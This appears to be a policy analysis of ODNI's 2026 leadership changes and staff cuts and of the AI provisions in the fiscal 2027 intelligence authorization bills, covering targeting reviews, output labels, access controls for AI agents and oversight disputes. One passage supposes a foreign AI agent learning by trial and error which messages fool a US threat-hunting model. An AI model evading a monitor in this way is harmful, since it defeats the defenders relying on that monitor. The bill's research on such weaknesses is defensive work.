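Bill Pulte, who had joined the administration in 2025 to regulate the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, was acting Director by June 19, 2026. Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was the next permanent Director. The Senate was due to vote on his nomination on July 28, and five Republican senators were calling him Director by August 5 in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal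 Year 2027* (2026). Pulte therefore ran the office for only weeks, but most of the year's known staff cuts came in that time.

Neither Pulte nor Clayton appears to have said publicly what will happen to the modernization effort. No known law or order created it, so a Director can rename it or let it lapse. Much of the work would continue anyway, because Congress requires the AI policies and the president has ordered the encryption work. A new Director has more freedom with projects that ODNI chose itself, such as the repository of authorizations.

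### Clayton's second job

Since October, Clayton has also led the White House's AI task force. DiMolfetta reported on October 5 that the role put Clayton in charge of discussions on "broad domestic technology and economic policy".

The two jobs could complement each other. The Office of Management and Budget and an interagency committee are responsible for the overdue policy on AI in national security systems, and a Director cannot order them to finish it faster. A Director who also speaks for the White House on AI has a better chance of getting it finished.

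The two jobs could also conflict. Under the Senate's intelligence bill, the Director would have to assess the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights. Clayton could favor a sale for economic reasons while being responsible for assessing its dangers. The National Intelligence Council, ODNI's senior analysts, would prepare the assessment with other agencies, which gives some protection against pressure from the top. The committee could not have planned for this conflict because it approved the bill more than four months before Clayton got his second job.

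Another section of the bill would specify that the Director has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. Clayton could still lead policy discussions, which do not require those powers. But he has less time for ODNI, and the office lost a deputy director in June.

### How far ODNI has shrunk

Gabbard announced in August 2025 that ODNI would shrink by more than 40 percent, which the office estimated would save more than $700 million a year. Pulte cut further, removing roughly 50 career and political staffers between June 19, 2026 and the middle of the next week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

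On July 28, hours before the vote on Clayton, Pulte announced a 30 percent reduction in ODNI staff. A fifth and "near final" round of dismissals was under way that day, but Pulte did not disclose how many people it affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

The percentages can't be added. If ODNI had started with 100 employees and carried out Gabbard's plan, about 60 would have remained, and a further 30 percent cut would leave about 42. But ODNI does not appear to have published how much of the first plan it completed, and Pulte may have calculated his 30 percent from a different staffing level.

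The savings ODNI claimed are also hard to check. For fiscal 2027, the Senate bill would authorize $568 million for the account that funds the Director's office, plus a classified amount. The published amount is smaller than the claimed yearly saving, so much of the saving would have to come from classified spending or other accounts.

Nobody seems to have reported what happened to the technology staff, and ODNI has not released a breakdown of how many of those who left worked on AI, cybersecurity or shared computer services. The Senate bill may lead to the loss of some technology posts. It would repeal the law that created the IC's chief data officer and require the Director to close the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, which Congress set up to help agencies adopt commercial technology.

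Clayton could keep a data officer without a law requiring one. ODNI's AI directive, ICD 505, assigned that officer to write the standards for documenting synthetic training data, so if Clayton doesn't keep one, he will need someone else to write them. The bill would also create a fellowship for IC employees to work at technology companies and bring the experience back to their own agencies, which would help those agencies more than ODNI.

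### Can a smaller office coordinate?

ODNI's argument for the cuts starts from its purpose, which is to coordinate agencies that have their own engineers, analysts and lawyers. A large central staff can easily end up repeating those agencies' work or asking them for paperwork. Tom Cotton made this point in 2025 when he described ODNI as an office meant to work with small staffs. Some Democrats seem to accept at least part of the argument, since five of the eight members of the Democratic caucus on the intelligence committee voted for the whole Senate bill, which would remove several of ODNI's offices and councils.

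The argument against the cuts is that coordination requires people who know the subject, and Congress keeps adding to their work. Five sections of the Senate bill's AI title give the Director new duties, and two more assign research to IARPA, which is part of ODNI. The export assessments could be especially demanding because the bill sets no minimum size for a sale. In January 2025, before any of these cuts, ODNI was 26 days late with an incomplete AI directive. A staff shortage may not have caused that delay, but having fewer people is unlikely to speed up the next set of rules.

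The cuts probably do the least harm to networks and data centers, since other agencies own and run most of them. They matter more for work that only ODNI can do for the whole IC, such as writing common standards or settling disputes over security approvals. This work may need only a few dozen good specialists. If so, the damage depends more on whether ODNI kept those people than on whether it cut 40 percent of its staff or far less.

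### An AI chief whom no law created

Congress has given duties to a "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer of the Intelligence Community" without establishing the position in law. Director Avril Haines designated someone for the role, and ICD 505 put that officer in charge of AI strategy for all 18 elements. But in July 2026, Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reported that the position did not exist in statute and that it was unclear whether anyone held it.

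The fiscal 2026 law is written as if the post of IC chief AI officer existed. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires the IC's chief information officer to identify reusable AI systems "in coordination with" the chief AI officer by December 18, 2026. Another section lets the Director choose a different official to set testing standards, but Section 6602 provides no alternative to the chief AI officer.

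If the position were vacant, the agency with the Persian translation model might not know where to send its notices of waivers and shutdowns, and there might be nobody responsible for acting on them.

The House bill would create the post within ODNI and make its holder the Director's chief adviser on AI. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would add more duties, including reviewing agencies' testing methods and setting up a process to track attacks on AI systems, but has no section creating the post. A final law with only the Senate's language would make the gap worse.

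ICD 505 already allows Clayton to name someone to the post without waiting for Congress. A statute would make the post harder for a later Director to abolish, but it would not ensure that the officer had enough staff or authority. ODNI may also have filled the job without announcing it, and could settle the question by publishing a name.

### Where the fiscal 2027 bills stand

The Senate committee approved its bill, S. 4615, by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, 2026. The House version, H.R. 9624, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was introduced on July 9. As in the previous year, congressional leaders then attached the intelligence act to the much larger annual defense bill. It is Division F of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose House text is dated December 8.

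That text was not yet law. The House Armed Services Committee released it as the final version, and the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day. But the Senate wanted to combine the defense bill with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government open after December 11, according to Marcia Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961, so some version will probably pass. If none does before this Congress ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start again.

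The provisions below come from the two committees' bills. Negotiators may have changed or dropped any of them, and only the version of Division F that Congress passes will bind the agencies. The table shows the Senate's main AI provisions, with deadlines counted from the day the act becomes law.

| Subject | What the Senate bill requires | Deadline | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal targeting | The Director reviews rules, then the ways agencies use AI | 60 and 90 days; report in 180 days | Intelligence committees |
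| Labels on AI output | The Director sets a policy | 60 days | No report required |
| AI agents | The Director reviews access controls, then issues guidance | One year for the review; none for the guidance | No report required |
| Novel uses | The Director gives advance notice | 90 days, then every 180 days | Intelligence committees, in classified form |
| Escalation and attacks by hostile AI | IARPA carries out research | Start in 90 days; briefing within 180 days | Intelligence committees and agency heads |
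| Chinese products | The Director's removal rules cover more companies | No new deadline | No new report |

### AI in lethal targeting

Intelligence agencies help the military find and identify targets, and some may use AI to do it. The Senate bill would require the Director to review the rules for using AI in intelligence that informs "targeting decisions with lethal effects". A second review would cover every process in which agencies use AI for that purpose.

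The resulting report would have to list the AI tools and state what each does, how much it does on its own, and whether a person must check its output before anyone else receives it. It would also have to explain how agencies warn users of a model's limits, such as the date its training data ends. A model whose data ends in March might still identify a building as a barracks after it became a hospital in June. The National Intelligence Council would separately study how frontier models, the most capable ones, could introduce bias or errors into targeting, and how to catch those mistakes.

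The bill would require a report answering Congress's basic questions about AI in targeting, which is a reasonable first step if the committee doesn't yet know how agencies use these tools. But the Director would then decide which policies to change. The bill would not ban any use of AI in targeting or require a person to approve each result. The report would be unclassified, with an optional secret annex, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it.

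Labels could help sooner. Suppose one agency's model identifies a truck in a satellite image as a missile launcher. A second agency runs the same model on another image of the truck and gets the same answer. A military planner who receives both reports may think that two analysts agree, when one model may have made the same mistake twice.

Under the Senate bill, a label would show that an agency used AI, which model it used, what the model did, and whom to contact with questions. The planner could then see that the two reports were not independent and ask for a human check. The label would have to stay attached and visible to anyone who later handled the data on an IC system, including people outside the agency that produced it.

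The bill's labeling rule covers only output that agencies use to develop intelligence likely to be useful for lethal targeting, and it requires visible labels only on IC systems. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes the rule more broadly, as marking "all outputs" for all users, including military personnel. If the planner copied the report to a separate military system, the label could disappear just before the decision it was meant to inform.

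### AI agents and access to secrets

The Senate bill defines an AI agent as a system that decides on a series of steps and carries them out itself. The definition excludes systems that only give a person information or advice.

Suppose the DIA analyst in the zero trust example asks an agent to collect everything relevant to the foreign missile factory she is studying. The agent may make thousands of requests in her name. If it has all her access rights, it could open files that she is allowed to see but doesn't need for this task. If it has its own account instead, the system needs a rule for how much of her clearance to pass on to it.

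The bill would give the Director a year to review whether the IC's access controls can handle AI agents. The review would have to judge whether agents can identify themselves as non-human and whether each action can be traced to a cleared person for whom the agent acted. For example, if an agent opens a file for an analyst, the log entry should show that the agent opened it on her behalf, so that investigators don't mistake the agent's behavior for hers.

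The Director could not allow an "external department or agency" to use IC information in an AI agent until the review is complete. The bill does not define the phrase, but it most likely means organizations outside the IC. A military supply office, for example, might have to stop an agent from reading NSA reports, while the DIA could keep using its own agents. The summary in the Senate committee's report omits this restriction, although the restriction could affect current work more than anything else in the section.

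After the review, the Director would issue guidance on agents. The bill lists sensible measures, including logs, ways to reverse unauthorized actions, continuous monitoring and a preference for open technical standards, but the Director would only have to "consider" them. A late review would prolong the restriction on outside agencies, so those agencies would have good reason to want ODNI to have enough experts to finish on time.

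### Advance notice and research on escalation

Congress usually learns about a classified technology from the agency that uses it. The Senate bill would require the Director to report every 180 days on novel uses of AI that any element was considering for the following year. A use would count as novel if the capability was missing from the agency's inventory, broke a restriction listed there, or was high-impact under executive branch policy. The reports would describe the risks, safeguards, tests and likely increases in cost, and would continue until October 2032.

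Members of the intelligence committees could object before an agency spent much money on the system or came to rely on it, but they could not formally veto it. An agency could avoid giving advance notice by moving quickly. If it thought of a new use in February, just after a report, and introduced it in April, the next report would not be due until August, and the bill requires no special notice in such cases. The administration could also shrink the third category by changing its own definition of a high-impact use.

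Two sections of the bill concern research by IARPA. The first would require IARPA to study how the IC's use of AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation, in which one country provokes another without intending to. For example, a model might flag fuel trucks at a foreign air base as preparation for an attack when they are there for an exercise. If American forces then went on alert, the other country might notice and prepare to fight. IARPA would have to simulate some such scenarios and look for ways to prevent them.

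The second would examine what happens when a hostile AI system interacts with the IC's AI. For instance, a foreign AI agent might learn by trial and error which messages fool an American threat-hunting model, and change its attack faster than a person could respond. IARPA would test advanced models in isolated environments to find such weaknesses.

Both schedules are very short. IARPA could wait up to 90 days to begin but would have to brief Congress within 180 days of the act becoming law, which could leave only about three months for the research. The shortest of IARPA's new AI projects with a published length lasts a year, so the first results will likely be a survey of known dangers with a few simulations. The bill also makes the work depend on available funding.

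### Wider limits on Chinese products

The Senate bill would expand the 2025 rules on DeepSeek, although ODNI has not yet published the guidelines those rules require. The removal requirement would apply to any product or service from a Chinese entity on one of three US government lists: the Commerce Department's trade restrictions, the Treasury Department's investment restrictions and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It would also cover contractors' national security systems.

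The current law on DeepSeek may not cover downloaded models. The new wording would clearly cover a listed company's downloaded models. If DeepSeek is not on one of the lists, it would remain unclear whether its downloaded models are covered. Agencies would also need to check the lists regularly, since the government can add a supplier after an agency has bought its product.

A separate change would extend a purchasing rule from the FBI to the whole IC, requiring a security assessment before an agency buys certain Chinese information technology. The bill would allow some purchases after an assessment, and its removal rules cover only particular companies. Kelly's office described the bill more broadly than its text supports, as prohibiting the IC from using or procuring products and services made in China.

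The bill would also restrict some models regardless of their country of origin. If a federal court found that a model had generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of a real person without that person's consent, agencies would have 180 days to remove the model. They could keep it if they added effective safeguards or justified a waiver on national security or research grounds. The same rule would apply if an agency head confirmed that a model failed certain federal standards on abusive content. This could affect popular commercial models, so an agency should check a vendor's safeguards before relying on one product.

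### Frontier models and the audit problem

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence put more emphasis on getting advanced AI to agencies, saying its bill would "significantly" increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence and cyber missions. Federal News Network found no further details on the funding in the unclassified text. An authorization act only sets policy and recommends amounts, and a separate appropriations law has to provide the money.

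Both committees want a larger role for the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which works on protecting AI systems. The House would write the expanded role into law. The Senate would have the center share intelligence on foreign threats with AI developers for a three-year trial, and provide a secure place for outside researchers to test models, including some unreleased ones. In its report, the Senate committee also told the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI to develop their own strategy for briefing AI companies. Unless the agencies coordinate, a company that suspects Chinese hackers of stealing its model could have three different offices to contact.

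The audit provisions may do more to test ODNI's claims about modernization. Agencies have had to produce audited financial statements each year since 2014, but only one IC element has ever received a clean audit, according to the House bill. A clean audit means the auditors found the statements accurate in all important respects. The bill would require better accounting systems and a complete cost for every program, project and activity in the National Intelligence Program. It would also forbid agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees.

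With reliable accounts, auditors could more easily check whether sharing classified cloud data centers halved costs, by comparing what the agencies spent before and after. Congress needs the performance measures it ordered in 2025 as well as the audits, because accounts would not show whether the agencies had bought the right thing. An agency could record every dollar of an AI contract correctly and still have a model that analysts refuse to use.

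### What the dissenting senators objected to

Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Jon Ossoff voted against the bill in committee. Wyden and Heinrich explained their votes in minority views, and neither mentioned the AI title. They jointly objected to classified activities that the bill's secret annex supports, and to the committee's failure to debate those activities.

Wyden had filed two amendments to the annex five days before the meeting. Cotton, as chairman, ruled that they had missed the committee's deadline, and the committee upheld his ruling by 9 votes to 8. Wyden wrote that he could not recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment in more than 25 years, no matter when a senator submitted it. The public can't tell whether the activities involve AI or network modernization. But the annex also contains the spending amounts, so a dispute over who may debate it affects how well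 senators can check both the activities and the spending.

In a separate statement, Wyden called the bill "a dramatic retreat" from congressional oversight. He objected that the Senate would no longer confirm the general counsels of ODNI and the CIA, or the heads of the National Counterterrorism Center and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. Two of these changes directly affect the modernization effort, because government lawyers decide what agencies may do with an AI model trained on Americans' data, and ODNI has told the counterintelligence center to act against foreign hackers but has not explained how. Confirmation hearings would let senators question the people responsible for both, though a post can stay empty for months while the Senate considers a nominee.

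The committee also rejected two of Wyden's amendments by 9 votes to 8. One would have strengthened whistleblower protections, and the other would have barred IC contractors from collecting and selling certain location data. Wyden argued that a company selling intelligence officers' locations creates a counterintelligence risk. That is hard to dispute, because the data could show where officers live even if their agency's networks are secure.

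Supporters of the bill raised different concerns in their additional views. Cotton and four other Republicans welcomed provisions that limit intelligence work to foreign threats and counterintelligence, which they presented as a response to abuses under President Biden. Michael Bennet, a Democrat who voted for the bill, praised its measures on the spread of AI technology to adversaries. He also wanted closer scrutiny of intelligence on Israel and the war with Iran.

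### Inspectors general, privacy officials and auditors

Each of these overseers can see only part of the modernization effort. The IC's inspector general investigates waste, fraud and misconduct in programs under the Director's authority, while several larger agencies have their own inspectors general. The House bill would give the IC's inspector general the same law enforcement powers as inspectors general in cabinet departments. Christopher Fox, the current IC inspector general, argued in a statement for a closed meeting on June 24 that the lack of these powers had held back oversight.

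Such powers could help if a contractor faked the security tests for an AI model and then destroyed the records. They would be less useful if the tests were honest but badly designed, because an investigator would need to understand AI to notice the flaws. The Senate's restriction on law enforcement powers applies to the Director, but the inspector general's office is part of ODNI. A final law with both provisions should make clear that the restriction doesn't cover the inspector general.

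Whistleblowers can point to problems that an investigator would not know to look for. The Senate bill would stop officials from delaying whistleblowers' complaints to Congress by withholding instructions on how to deliver them securely. A whistleblower at an agency who did not receive those instructions within seven days could go to Congress without them. Wyden supported this change but thought it did too little for people who feared retaliation.

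ODNI's Civil Liberties Protection Officer has a much smaller role in the Senate's AI title. The NSA's center would have to consult the officer about its program for sharing intelligence with AI companies, but the sections on targeting, agents and novel uses contain no similar requirement. That is a weakness in the section on agents, because agents could combine records about an American from several databases faster than a privacy official could review a single request. The Director could still involve privacy staff, and existing rules on Americans' data would still apply.

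In December 2025, GAO reported that ODNI did not properly check the reliability of the data that agencies gave it on security clearances. The Senate committee shared that concern but credited ODNI with carrying out many of GAO's earlier recommendations. If ODNI accepts agencies' figures on threat hunting or AI use in the same way, its totals could include mistakes or combine figures that agencies counted differently.

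Congress may also lose some information. The Senate bill would repeal a list of reports and briefings that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. One of the cuts affects reporting on exemptions from cybersecurity requirements for national security systems. The repeals would reduce agencies' paperwork, but Congress can use reports on exemptions to see where old systems still can't meet the rules, which would help it oversee a program meant to replace such systems.
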